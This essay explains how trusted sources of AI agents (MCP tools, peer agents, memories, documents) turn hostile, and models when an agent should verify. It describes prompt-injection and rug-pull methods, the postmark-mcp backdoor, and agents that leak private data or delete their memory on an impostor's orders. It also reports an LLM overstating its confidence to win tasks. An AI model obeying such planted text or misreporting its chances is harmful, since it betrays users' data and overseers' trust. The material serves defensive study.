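# When a trusted source turns hostile in multi-agent and tool-using AI systems

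## How agents come to rely on tools, peers, memories and documents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, which are software functions that do things like look something up, send a message or move money. It gets most of what it needs for a given task from sources outside the model, namely tools, other agents, saved notes and collections of documents. The agent and the people who run it tend to check a source less after it has been right many times. This becomes a problem when the source turns hostile. An attacker may have taken it over or altered it, or its owner may have planned the attack from the start and waited for a payment worth stealing. The defences, which include integrity checks, anomaly detection, reputation scores and the withdrawal of access, mostly come from older branches of computer security, and nearly all of them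 are harder to apply to a source with a spotless record.

### One invoice

Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent receives an ordinary request: pay the March invoice from a supplier called Harrow Paper, for 8,000 dollars. (The company, the supplier and the figures are invented.)

The agent first needs to know which tools it has. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect an agent to its tools. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides MCP into three parts: the host, which is the application the model runs in; a client inside the host, which sends requests; and the servers, which offer the tools. Under the protocol's rules (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary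 language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool. Here it chooses one described as "Fetch an invoice and the supplier's payment details" and produces a call containing the tool's name and the invoice number. The client forwards the call, and the server returns a block of text: Harrow Paper, 8,000 dollars, due 31 March, account ending 4471.

The bookkeeping agent needs to know whether the delivery of paper arrived. It can't see the warehouse, so it asks a peer agent, another agent in the same system, which handles purchasing. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, standardises these exchanges. Anbiaee and colleagues explain that each agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable file of what it can do, and that one agent sends tasks to another and receives the results. The purchasing agent replies that the delivery was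 complete on 4 March. A language model produced that reply, and it had its own sources.

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so many agents have a memory store, a set of records that the agent or its team saves and can read in later sessions. For example, an agent might search its store for "Harrow Paper" and find a note it wrote in January that the supplier has moved banks and its new account ends in 4471.

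Finally, the agent checks the company's payment policy, which is in a folder of several thousand documents, too many to fit in the model's input at once. In a process called retrieval, a search program finds the passages that best match the question and copies them into the input. Here it finds a paragraph that exempts invoices below 10,000 dollars from needing a second signature. The agent then calls the payment tool, which sends the money.

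The agent based its decision on five pieces of text, none of them written by the user: a tool description, a tool result, a colleague's reply, a note and a policy.

### One stream of text

All five reached the model in the same place, the context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes its contents as a single continuous stream. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark text as the developer's instructions, the user's request or tool output. They intend the developer's instructions to take priority over the user's, and they intend the model to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it.

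The ranking is weak inside the model. Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on passages with identical words but different tags, so that the probes could detect only the effect of the tags. When text was written in a user's style but tagged as tool output, the probes mostly classified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where this confusion between style and tag was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest. The probes could detect the confusion before the model generated any text.

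Prompt injection exploits this weakness. A prompt injection is any text in a tool output, message or document that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. An example would be a line in the footer of the Harrow Paper invoice that told the accounts department to send all future payments elsewhere, if the agent complied. Because sources share one context window, text from one can also affect how the agent uses another. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, points out that a compromised server can plant instructions that carry over into later calls, including calls to uncompromised servers.

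Mixing commands with content is an old mistake. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem in LLMs to one in the old telephone network, which carried voices and switching commands on the same channel, so people could control the switch by whistling into the phone. In the 1980s, a new signalling system stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Programmers can now protect databases in a similar way, by sending queries in a form that stops the database from treating a user's input as a command.

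Language models may never be able to reliably separate data from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model doesn't distinguish between the two because it only predicts the next token, a small piece of text. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can induce it to misuse.

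Training has still greatly reduced the success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026 for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and on 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, which arrive in material the agent processes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8. They never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

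Those are good numbers, but they cover only part of the danger from a bad source, because every attack in such tests contains an instruction. The January note only makes a factual claim, and it is stored where the agent keeps its facts. If the note is false and the account ending in 4471 belongs to a thief, even a model that ignores every planted instruction would send the money.

### Genuine, correct, entitled

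The false note, the planted footer and the impostor are three different kinds of failure. People use "trusted" for all three, which causes a good deal of confusion about what a given defence does.

Authentication checks whether a source is the one it claims to be, for example whether the server that answered a call is the company's actual accounting provider. Cryptography is good at this. Agent2Agent, for instance, relies on signed tokens and OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access without sharing passwords. Dhamsania recounts that MCP launched with no authorization framework and left authorization to each server's developer. A March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth, a June revision aimed to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for other services, and two more revisions have since tightened the rules. Servers built in the first year may not have been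 updated to follow the newer rules.

A source is reliable if what it reports is correct. A genuine server can return the wrong account number because a clerk mistyped it or a thief got into the supplier's records, and the connection will still authenticate. Checking the format of the output does not help much either. An MCP tool can publish a schema for its output, and under the Model Context Protocol, clients should validate results against that schema. If the schema allows only digits, validation would catch an account number with a letter in it, but not one that belongs to somebody else.

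A source has authority if it may direct what the agent does. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the security of agents depends on this kind of context, and that most existing defences are wrong to focus on whether an instruction sounds malicious. For each of the 45 injection tasks in two standard test suites, AgentDojo and WASP, one team member constructed a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same thing done. For example, one test attack changes the recipient of a recurring payment, which a user might also request after a landlord or utility changes its billing details. A single person judged what was plausible, and was looking for plausible cases, but the published examples are hard to dispute. Deciding whether an instruction is an attack therefore requires knowing who issued it and whether they had the right to, as well as what it says.

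A source can have authority over one thing and none over another. Harrow Paper's invoice is good evidence of what Harrow Paper wants to be paid, but it has no authority to change how the company pays its bills. The policy document can set the limit for a second signature because the company has given it that authority. Only the company can decide whether the purchasing agent may order payments as well as report deliveries, and the agent can't give itself that authority by claiming it in a message.

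David C cites a suggestion from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would let an agent that has read Harrow Paper's invoice do only what Harrow Paper may do, which does not include paying Harrow Paper out of the company's account. A person, or a separate program that never reads the invoice's free text, would have to release the money.

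Even a complete check of authority would leave the false note in place. Siu and colleagues propose that a system check four things at every step: who issued the command, whether the overall task is authorised, whether the action serves that task, and whether information is crossing a boundary it should not cross. None of these directly tests whether a report from a permitted source is true. The last comes closest, since it covers where stored knowledge came from and whether the current task may use it.

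### Trust as forgone checking

An agent's trust in a source is best understood as relying on it without checking, and can be measured by the checks the agent skips. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent believes, if it believes anything. The bookkeeping agent could compare the account number with the one on the last ten payments, ask a person to telephone the supplier, or ask the warehouse system as well as its peer about the delivery. If it does none of these, it trusts its sources a great deal, even if it writes that it is being careful. The definition also suits experiments, because a researcher can attach a penalty to checking and count how often an agent still checks.

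Some of this trust is sensible. Let *p* be the probability that the account number is wrong, *L* the loss if the payment goes astray, *d* the chance that a check catches the error and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a telephone call to check the 8,000-dollar invoice costs 4 dollars of staff time and catches eight in ten wrong account numbers. The call is worth making only if more than one in 1,600 such payments has a wrong number. Over-trust means checking less than the real risk and the stakes warrant. Nobody can observe *p*, the probability of an error, so people usually estimate it from how the source has behaved so far.

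Checking everything would also defeat the purpose of delegating, because an agent that reworks everything its purchasing peer reports has done that peer's job. Every check relies on a source of its own. Comparing the account number with past payments, for example, means trusting the payment history. A second source helps when it is unlikely to fail together with the first, but the agent eventually has to trust some source without checking it.

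In practice, people grant trust early and all at once, and for tools this happens mainly at installation. According to a March blog post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), most clients treat installation as the sign that a server is trustworthy and draw no finer distinctions afterwards. The protocol's official overview also requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but concedes that the protocol cannot enforce this.

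Annotations show how the two moments merge. They are labels that a server attaches to its own tools, such as a hint that a tool is read-only, which a client may rely on to skip the confirmation step. But a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore tells clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, so whoever installed the server still has to decide whether to trust it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers responded by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

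According to the maintainers' post, developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which limits the files and connections an agent can reach. Sandboxing makes sense for an agent that writes code, but it is less useful for one whose job is to send money to outsiders.

When someone signs in to the accounting service once, the client receives a token that it can use for later calls without anyone approving them again. Nobody seems to have measured how often users review what they have approved. The principles in the protocol's overview call for consent before access and before use but set no expiry date for it, even though a server's list of tools may change after the user consents.

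Memories and documents often become sources without even one approval. A policy becomes a source when anyone with write access saves it to the right folder. The agent wrote the January note, perhaps after reading an email from someone claiming to work at Harrow Paper. Unless the store recorded where the note came from, by March it looks just like something the company's own accountant had confirmed.

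## What it means for a trusted source to turn hostile

The accounting server that supplied Harrow Paper's bank details may have been accurate for two years. If it returns a thief's account number this morning, the reply will look like the hundreds before it, and the bookkeeping agent will probably pay. But a clerk's typing mistake could produce the same reply, so a wrong number alone doesn't show that the source has turned hostile.

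A trusted source turns hostile when somebody starts deliberately using it against the people who rely on it. To fit this definition, the source must have served those people about as well as they believed until then, and it must keep the identity by which they know it, such as a name, a web address or a login.

The definition requires deliberate misuse, so honest mistakes don't count. AuthZed's timeline of MCP breaches lists a bug that Asana, which makes a project-management tool, found in its own MCP server in June 2025. The bug could have let one customer see another's projects and tasks. In March 2026 the security firm UpGuard found an MCP server that exposed a private equity firm's sensitive data to anyone on the internet. According to UpGuard's *Shared Context*, the data stayed open over a weekend, until UpGuard wrote to two employees at their personal addresses. Mistakes like these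 can do as much damage as a theft, but a thief can choose when to act and wait for the largest payment of the year.

A source can also get worse without anyone attacking it. If the accounting provider stops updating its records, the bank details it holds will go out of date one supplier at a time, with no single moment when the source changed. An attacker could imitate this decline by corrupting a few records a month, but the source would meet the definition of turning hostile from the first false record.

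An impostor fails the first condition because it has no period of good service of its own. UpGuard gives the example of attackers who publish code as "acitons/artifact" and wait for developers to mistype "actions/artifact". Marketplaces for MCP servers do little to stop such attacks. OX Security, another security firm, found that nine of 11 accepted a malicious server without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

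The definition doesn't depend on what the owner intended while the source behaved well, because people who rely on a source can observe its conduct but not its owner's plans. A source built for theft but run honestly for a year therefore turns hostile on the day the theft begins. The definition also doesn't require the attacker to own or control the source.

That leaves five routes by which the accounting server could turn:

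- The provider's owner, honest until now, decides to divert payments.
- An outsider breaks into the honest provider's systems.
- The provider was a front from the beginning, and its owner gave out correct details until a payment worth stealing came along.
- The server works as designed, but it passes on an invoice in which somebody has written a false account number or an instruction to the agent.
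- The provider closes down and lets its web address lapse, and a stranger buys the address and answers the agent's calls.

### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp

The best-known case is postmark-mcp, a small package containing an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. A developer with the username phanpak uploaded it on 15 September 2025 to npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Ten days later Koi, a company that sells software for vetting such packages, reported that the first fifteen versions had worked properly but that version 1.0.16 secretly copied users' emails to an outsider. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious code, records that the package "turned malicious in v1.0.16".

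The attack was a single line of code that filled in the blind-copy field of outgoing emails with an address at giftshop.club. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reprints the whole program from the last release, 1.0.18, and that line is the only notable difference from the harmless 1.0.15. Recipients can't see a blind copy, and the agent couldn't see this one either, because the address appeared in neither the tool's inputs nor its reply. The agent supplied a recipient, a subject and a text, as before, and the tool replied that the email had been sent successfully, listing the recipient and subject the agent had given. Clients couldn't detect the change from the version number either, because the program in release 1.0.18 still reported its version to them as 1.0.0.

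The package had two tools for sending email, one for ordinary messages and one for messages built from a saved template. In the code that Snyk reprints, only the first contains the blind copy, so Koi's claim that the package copied every email is slightly too broad. Ordinary messages could still include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

Estimates of the damage are much less certain than the account of the code. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and Koi reports 1,500 a week. These can both be right, since the package was on npm for only about ten days. Koi, which admitted it was guessing, assumed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use, took this to mean about 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which yields 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. npm's counter also includes downloads by automated systems that copy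 or scan new packages, so the number of real users could be far below 300. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives a figure of 15,000 users, which appears to be a mistake, because a fifth of 15,000 is 3,000 and the same article repeats Koi's 300.

The developer did not respond to Koi or Infosecurity Magazine but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying email until their users removed them.

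### Was it ever trustworthy?

Koi described the incident as a betrayal. The developer seemed to be a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a page of legitimate projects, and Koi speculated that the motive was money troubles or an offer too good to refuse. If so, the package's owner turned hostile. Postmark described a plan that was hostile from the start, in which someone created a fake package in its name, "built trust over 15 versions", and then added the backdoor. Postmark had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

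The dates fit Postmark's account better. Koi warned of tools that behave well for months before they turn, but the fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp came out over about two days, between the first release on 15 September and version 1.0.16 on 17 September. An honest developer could have turned malicious in that time, but it would have been a quick change. The early versions may also not have been meant to build trust, since so many releases in two days could just as easily be somebody trying to get the program to work.

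The copying makes the betrayal story even harder to believe. Postmark had a genuine MCP server on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Infosecurity Magazine identifies its author as Jabal Torres, a technical marketing designer at Postmark. According to Koi, the attacker copied that code, added the malicious line and published the result on npm under the same name. The code Snyk reprints still lists Torres as its author. Snyk's analysts couldn't say at the time whether the GitHub project was involved, and the project disappeared from public view at about the time they published.

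postmark-mcp was an impostor from its first day in the sense that it did not come from Postmark. A developer who looked for it in Postmark's documentation would not have found it and could have decided not to install it. As a tool for sending email, it was reliable for two days, until version 1.0.16, so it narrowly meets the definition of a turned source. Two days is too short to make it a good example of trust earned through long service. Most of the people who installed it were probably relying on Postmark's name, and perhaps on the developer's other work, which included 31 more packages on npm.

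### The rug pull

Postmark-mcp is also an example of a rug pull, a change to a tool's description or behaviour after the user has approved it. The term comes from cryptocurrency, where promoters of a new coin attract investors and then disappear with the money. In AI systems it refers to the change itself, whether it is made by an owner who changes sides, an intruder, a patient attacker or the buyer of an old address.

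Invariant Labs, a security company, had demonstrated the other form of rug pull in April 2025, five months before postmark-mcp. Its researchers connected an agent to two servers, a working one for WhatsApp and one of their own that offered a random fact of the day. The user approved the trivia tool when its description was harmless. The trivia server later replaced that description with one containing instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. After reading the new description, the agent sent them through the genuine WhatsApp server, without needing to call the trivia tool.

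The WhatsApp server was neither malicious nor altered at any point. A user who carefully vets the server that holds their private messages can still have them stolen through another server that provides jokes or trivia, which few people would think to vet.

Invariant's attack changed the text that the model reads, while the postmark-mcp attack changed the tool's code, so a defence that works against one may fail against the other. A client that pins or signs tool definitions to detect changes would catch the new trivia description but miss the added blind copy. A model trained to ignore planted instructions might also resist the trivia description, but postmark-mcp contained no instruction to ignore.

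### A break-in at Mittwald

The clearest case of an outsider exploiting an honest source comes from Mittwald, a German web host. It ran an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel for managing sites. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that attackers compromised 56 customer projects through a flaw in that server and went unnoticed for eight days.

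*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises in English a timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on 7 November. The attacker first tested the flaw on the evening of 21 October, when system administrators were busy with PHP2Shell, a serious flaw in the web language PHP. From 23 October the attacker registered test accounts and used the platform like an ordinary customer, while also trying simple attacks. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the Mittwald flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on 4 November and switched the MCP server off.

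The attacker stole session tokens, which let a client keep acting for a customer who has signed in once. Anyone who holds a token can use it without the customer's password or second factor, because the service has already checked them. Each stolen token gave access to every project its customer could reach. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked other access keys as a precaution.

The Mittwald case counts as a source turning hostile, not just a data breach, because deliberate use of a source against its customers includes misuse of the access they gave it. Customers had accepted the server's replies and let it hold a working key to their accounts, and the attacker used the key. The published accounts describe no false replies to customers' assistants, so an agent connected to the server may have received correct answers throughout those eight days. A definition based only on a source's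 outputs would exclude this case, and an agent that monitored only the quality of the replies would have had no warning.

Mittwald has not explained the flaw behind the breach. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, notes that it could have been in the company's own code or in an MCP library, which would matter to everyone else who uses that library. Mittwald's detailed report, promised for the week of 9 November, had not appeared by 13 November. Meyer believes that the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer, but ordinary scripts are also fast and Mittwald couldn't clearly rule them out. The attackers struck again in the night before 12 November, through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald found no sign that they had reached its internal systems this time, and it kept the MCP server offline.

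An outsider can turn many sources hostile at once by breaking into a service they share, even if every source's owner is honest and careful. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, found a configuration bug at a service that hosts MCP servers. The bug exposed an administrator's credentials, which gave access to more than 3,000 servers and the secrets customers had stored there. The service fixed the bug quickly, and GitGuardian reported no evidence that anybody had exploited it. The danger extends beyond MCP: the software company Vercel traced a theft of customer data to an employee's use of an outside AI tool, Context.ai, according to heise online's *Attack on Next.js manufacturer Vercel*.

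### Honest servers, hostile text

An attacker can send hostile instructions through a trusted server without breaking into it if the server delivers text written by strangers. GitHub's MCP server gives an agent access to code projects, including their "issues", the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public project. Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used this access. According to AuthZed's account, an issue contained a prompt injection, and the agent that read it copied material from private projects, including salary information, into a public proposal for a code change. The agent could do this because its owner had given it a single access token for both private and public projects.

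GitHub's server had returned the issue exactly as its author wrote it. The server's code, owner and behaviour had not changed, so it is a little unfair to call it hostile, but it still meets the definition because the attacker deliberately used it against the person relying on it. One item it delivered was hostile, and the next issue might be fine. Judging the source as a whole is therefore of little use here, since blocking GitHub would be excessive and trusting everything that arrives through it would be reckless. The same holds for a shared folder of policies or an agent's own notes, where a poisoned memory can sit among thousands of good ones.

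### Names that change hands

Someone else can take over a source's name after its owner gives it up. OX Security examined 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers from five registries and found 5,095 distinct host names after removing duplicates. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, reports that 2.3 per cent of the names, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for between 4 and 12 dollars a year. A buyer would take over an established identity and receive requests from any agent still set up to call it.

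OX reported a risk but no actual takeover, and the risk involved six of 5,095 names, or about one in 850. An expired address stops responding, so many of its users will have noticed and stopped using it. The most exposed agents are those that nobody maintains, which keep calling the expired address and would receive replies from whoever registers it next. Authentication would offer little protection because web certificate authorities mostly check who currently controls a domain, so the new owner could get a valid certificate.

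Even when a server's owner hasn't changed, reading its published code wouldn't show whether the server can still be trusted. Bustan points out that a server running on somebody else's machine can use entirely different code from that in its public repository. The operator can also move the server after a company has approved it, for example from an American address to one in another country.

Identity is the hardest part of the definition to apply. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a good test of it. The researchers gave agents email accounts, memory and access to the chat service Discord, then let colleagues try to mislead the agents. One colleague changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent already knew the owner, it noticed that the user ID was different and refused. In a new private channel, it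 relied on the display name, accepted the impostor as its owner and obeyed orders that included deleting its own memory files.

The destructive orders are better described as impersonation than as a trusted source turning hostile. They came under a display name that had always given legitimate orders, so the source turned only if that name is its identity. By user ID, the orders came from a new account with no record, and the owner never turned. The user ID is the better test because the agent could tell the two accounts apart and had done so in the other channel. Checking it would have stopped the impersonation. With an expired domain, the address is often the only identity the agent's software checks, and the domain's new owner really does hold it. A name has changed hands, in the sense meant here, when the strongest identity check in use still passes. By the same test, postmark-mcp was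 both an impostor of Postmark and a turned source in its own right, because phanpak's account published the good and bad versions.

The routes leave different traces, and some leave nothing that an agent could find in the source's replies.

| Route | What changes | What stays the same | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner changes sides | The owner's aims, then the code, descriptions or replies | Name, address, owner and credentials | A comparison of old and new versions; replies that conflict with an independent record |
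| An outsider takes over an honest source | Who can use the server or the keys it holds | Name, address and legal owner; often the replies too | The provider's access logs; customers' accounts showing logins or keys they don't recognise |
| A patient attacker was hostile from the start | Only the conduct | Name, owner and the owner's aims | Before the attack, the owner's background and whether the named company vouches for the source; afterwards, the changed code or replies |
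| An honest source passes on hostile text | What third parties have written | The server, its code and its owner | The origin of each passage; actions that the user's task doesn't call for |
| A name or address passes to a new owner | The owner, and usually the code | The name or address, and every check that depends on it | Domain or account records; a period of silence before the source returns; a new signing key |

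## What a good record proves about a source

Two years of correct answers from the accounting server are strong evidence that its operators are competent. Those answers are much weaker evidence that the operators won't steal the next large payment, because a thief waiting for that payment would have given correct answers too.

Economists described this problem in the 1980s. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that slight uncertainty about a player's payoffs can give that player a reason to build a reputation early in a game, for example for being benevolent. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who must decide whether to trust a partner with unknown motives. The partner becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate information or useful services, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that trust.

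### The argument from patience

The argument assumes that a patient attacker behaves well until an attack is worthwhile. The attack on xz, a file-compression library used in many versions of Linux, is a better example of this than postmark-mcp, which gave two days of good service. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody calling themselves Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and did useful work for more than two years. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and according to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer didn't need anyone's approval to do so. In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in the library that let an attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it about a month later.

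An attacker who waits like this is about as likely to behave well as an honest source. Even with full knowledge of the attack, the timeline's author thought Tan's early patches seemed fine. The clues were outside the work, in emails from strangers demanding that the project's founder bring in a new maintainer. Many of their addresses appear nowhere else online.

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. A long run of correct results counts heavily against incompetence, because an incompetent source can't keep producing them. It hardly counts against bad intent, since a patient attacker can produce the same run.

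People seem to judge each other in much the same way. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) describes a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. Someone who sees a player slam-dunk a basketball will be confident of the player's ability, because nobody can do it without ability. Someone who sees an honest act will be less sure that the person is honest, since dishonest people also have reasons to behave honestly. A single dishonest act, however, is usually enough to convince people that someone is dishonest. The theory describes how people judge and doesn't show that they judge correctly, but here their judgments fit the logic. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes formal models of trust that also separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate.

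### Fifty clean results

Bayes' rule makes the argument quantitative. Given some evidence, the probability of each type of source is proportional to its probability before that evidence times the chance that such a source would produce it.

Suppose that 78 per cent of the sources a company might use are honest and competent, and get 1 per cent of their results wrong. Another 20 per cent are honest but incompetent, and get 20 per cent wrong. The last 2 per cent are patient attackers, who imitate the competent sources exactly, down to the error rate. (These figures are invented.) After *n* clean results, the three types have these weights:

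- competent: 0.78 × 0.99ⁿ
- incompetent: 0.20 × 0.80ⁿ
- patient attackers: 0.02 × 0.99ⁿ

Each weight divided by the sum of all three gives a probability. After 50 clean results the attackers' weight is 0.0121 and the sum is 0.4840, so the chance that the source is an attacker is 2.5 per cent.

| Clean results | Competent | Incompetent | Patient attacker | Chance of an honest mistake next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
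| 0 | 78% | 20% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 0.0006% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 97.5% | practically 0 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The attackers' share rises slightly because the record eliminates the incompetent sources and leaves the others in their original proportions. There are 39 competent sources for every attacker both at the start and after 500 results. The first 50 results are still useful because they cut the chance of an honest mistake by nearly four-fifths.

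The risk that remains after a clean record depends almost entirely on the real share of sources that are patient attackers, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that share. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in 50, the remaining risk would be about one in 8,000.

### Attackers who give up, hurry or slip

Good conduct takes time and money, so some would-be attackers will never build a long record. If nine in ten of them give up before the fiftieth result, the chance that a source with 50 clean results is an attacker drops from 2.5 to 0.26 per cent. But the attackers most likely to persist are those who expect to steal the most. Some records also take little work or money to build. Whoever published postmark-mcp copied a working program, and a source that charges for its services earns money while it builds its record.

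A clean record is also stronger evidence when attackers are impatient or imitate good work badly. If each attacker has a 2 per cent chance of striking on any given job, attackers make up 0.9 per cent of the sources with 50 clean results. If they wait but make errors at a rate of 5 per cent, the share is 0.3 per cent. In both cases it keeps falling as the record gets longer. But if half the attackers are hasty and the other half are perfectly patient, the share never drops below about 1.3 per cent, and the attackers who remain are nearly all patient ones. The timeline of the xz attack relays speculation that Tan, the attacker, moved sooner because a planned change to Linux would have defeated the attack. By then Tan had done more than two years of good work.

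Flaws in a hostile source's imitation of a reliable one are easier to detect when someone tests the source closely. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tools that behave almost normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the agent's final call contains a hidden combination of settings. For example, one search tool turns harmful only if the agent exports results with cross-checking switched off. The researchers trained a model to judge the final call together with the tool's behaviour in three trial calls. The best version let through 4.2 per cent of the harmful calls and blocked 5.0 per cent of the harmless ones, so the imitations did leave traces. On unfamiliar cases its overall score, which penalises both kinds of error, fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100. A real tool of this kind could build up thousands of clean results from agents that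 leave cross-checking on, and none of those results would show what it does when cross-checking is off.

### More to lose, and more to steal

A long record might itself discourage an attack, because a trusted source has future business to protect. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when this is true. In their model, an AI agent with a better reputation handles more of its customers' money. It can go on earning a fee on that money, or steal part of it once and start again with almost no reputation. A better reputation therefore increases both the fees it would lose and the amount it could take. If each job changes the reputation only slightly, and the agent has posted no deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when

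*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

Here *θ* is the share of the money that the agent can steal, *f* is its fee, and *β* is how much it values next period's income relative to this period's. The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever.

In the paper's numerical examples, the agent can steal 70 per cent and earns a fee of 6 per cent, so a theft is worth nearly 12 periods of fees. If *β* is 0.9, working honestly forever is worth only 10 periods of fees, and a better reputation makes theft more tempting. Raising *β* to 0.95 doubles the value of honest work to 20 periods, and a better reputation then makes theft less tempting. The condition gives only the direction of the change, so a growing temptation may still be too weak to act on.

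The objection is therefore sound for a source with steady business and a long future, but much weaker when a payment is unusually large. On the same figures, stealing from a payment five times the usual volume would be worth 58 periods of fees. The objection also fails for an owner who is about to leave the market and for an intruder who never earned the fees.

A source must also expect to be caught. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models agents that may exaggerate their chances of success to win work. After each result, the user updates her beliefs about both the agent's honesty and its ability. The more she trusts its honesty, the more readily she puts a failure down to bad luck. Above a certain level of trust, the agent's reputation survives a failure, and a strategic agent's best policy is to exaggerate every time, however much it values future work. When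 a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. Exaggeration is less serious than theft, but the same reasoning applies to a theft that looks like a mistake. Suppose that after 50 clean results, the attackers in the earlier example start to strike on one job in 50. A wrong account number would then be 20 times as likely to be an honest slip as an attack, and a sensible company would probably forgive it.

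### Honest until somebody breaks in

An attacker can also take over an honest source, as happened with Mittwald's server. Suppose the chance of a takeover is the same every month, *h*, and that an intruder strikes at once. The chance that a source survives *n* months and is taken over in the next is (1 − *h*)ⁿ × *h*. Dividing this by the chance of surviving the *n* months, (1 − *h*)ⁿ, gives the risk for next month, which is *h* however long the record is. A source with a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent has a 5.8 per cent chance of being taken over within five years, but if it gets through those five years, its risk next month is still 0.1 per cent. If intruders wait before striking, one may also be inside already.

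This is a little too pessimistic, because some owners are more careful than others and a long clean record is evidence of care. But the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose half of all sources have a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent and the other half 2 per cent. A source picked at random has a monthly risk of 1.05 per cent, which falls only to 0.83 per cent after two clean years. Popular sources may also attract more intruders, which would push the risk back up.

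Older evidence loses value faster when something about the source is known to have changed. In one of the simulated collaborations in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a partner's software changes after the first job, which affects its performance on one kind of task but not another. How much the first result still matters depends on how likely the partner is to have kept its ability. The same applies when a tool gets a new owner or a new version.

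### When to check

The earlier rule for when a check pays for itself becomes simpler if the check always reveals the harm in time to prevent it. With *p* as the probability of harm, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the check, the agent should check when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / *p*.

With a risk of 2.5 per cent, a check is worth making when the possible loss is more than 40 times the cost of the check. A 4-dollar telephone call is therefore worth making for any payment above 160 dollars. Harrow Paper's invoice is for 8,000 dollars, so paying it unchecked would lose 200 dollars on average, and the call is clearly worth making despite the source's perfect record. These figures count only theft. If an honest mistake would cost as much, including the 1 per cent chance of one lowers the multiple from 40 to about 29.

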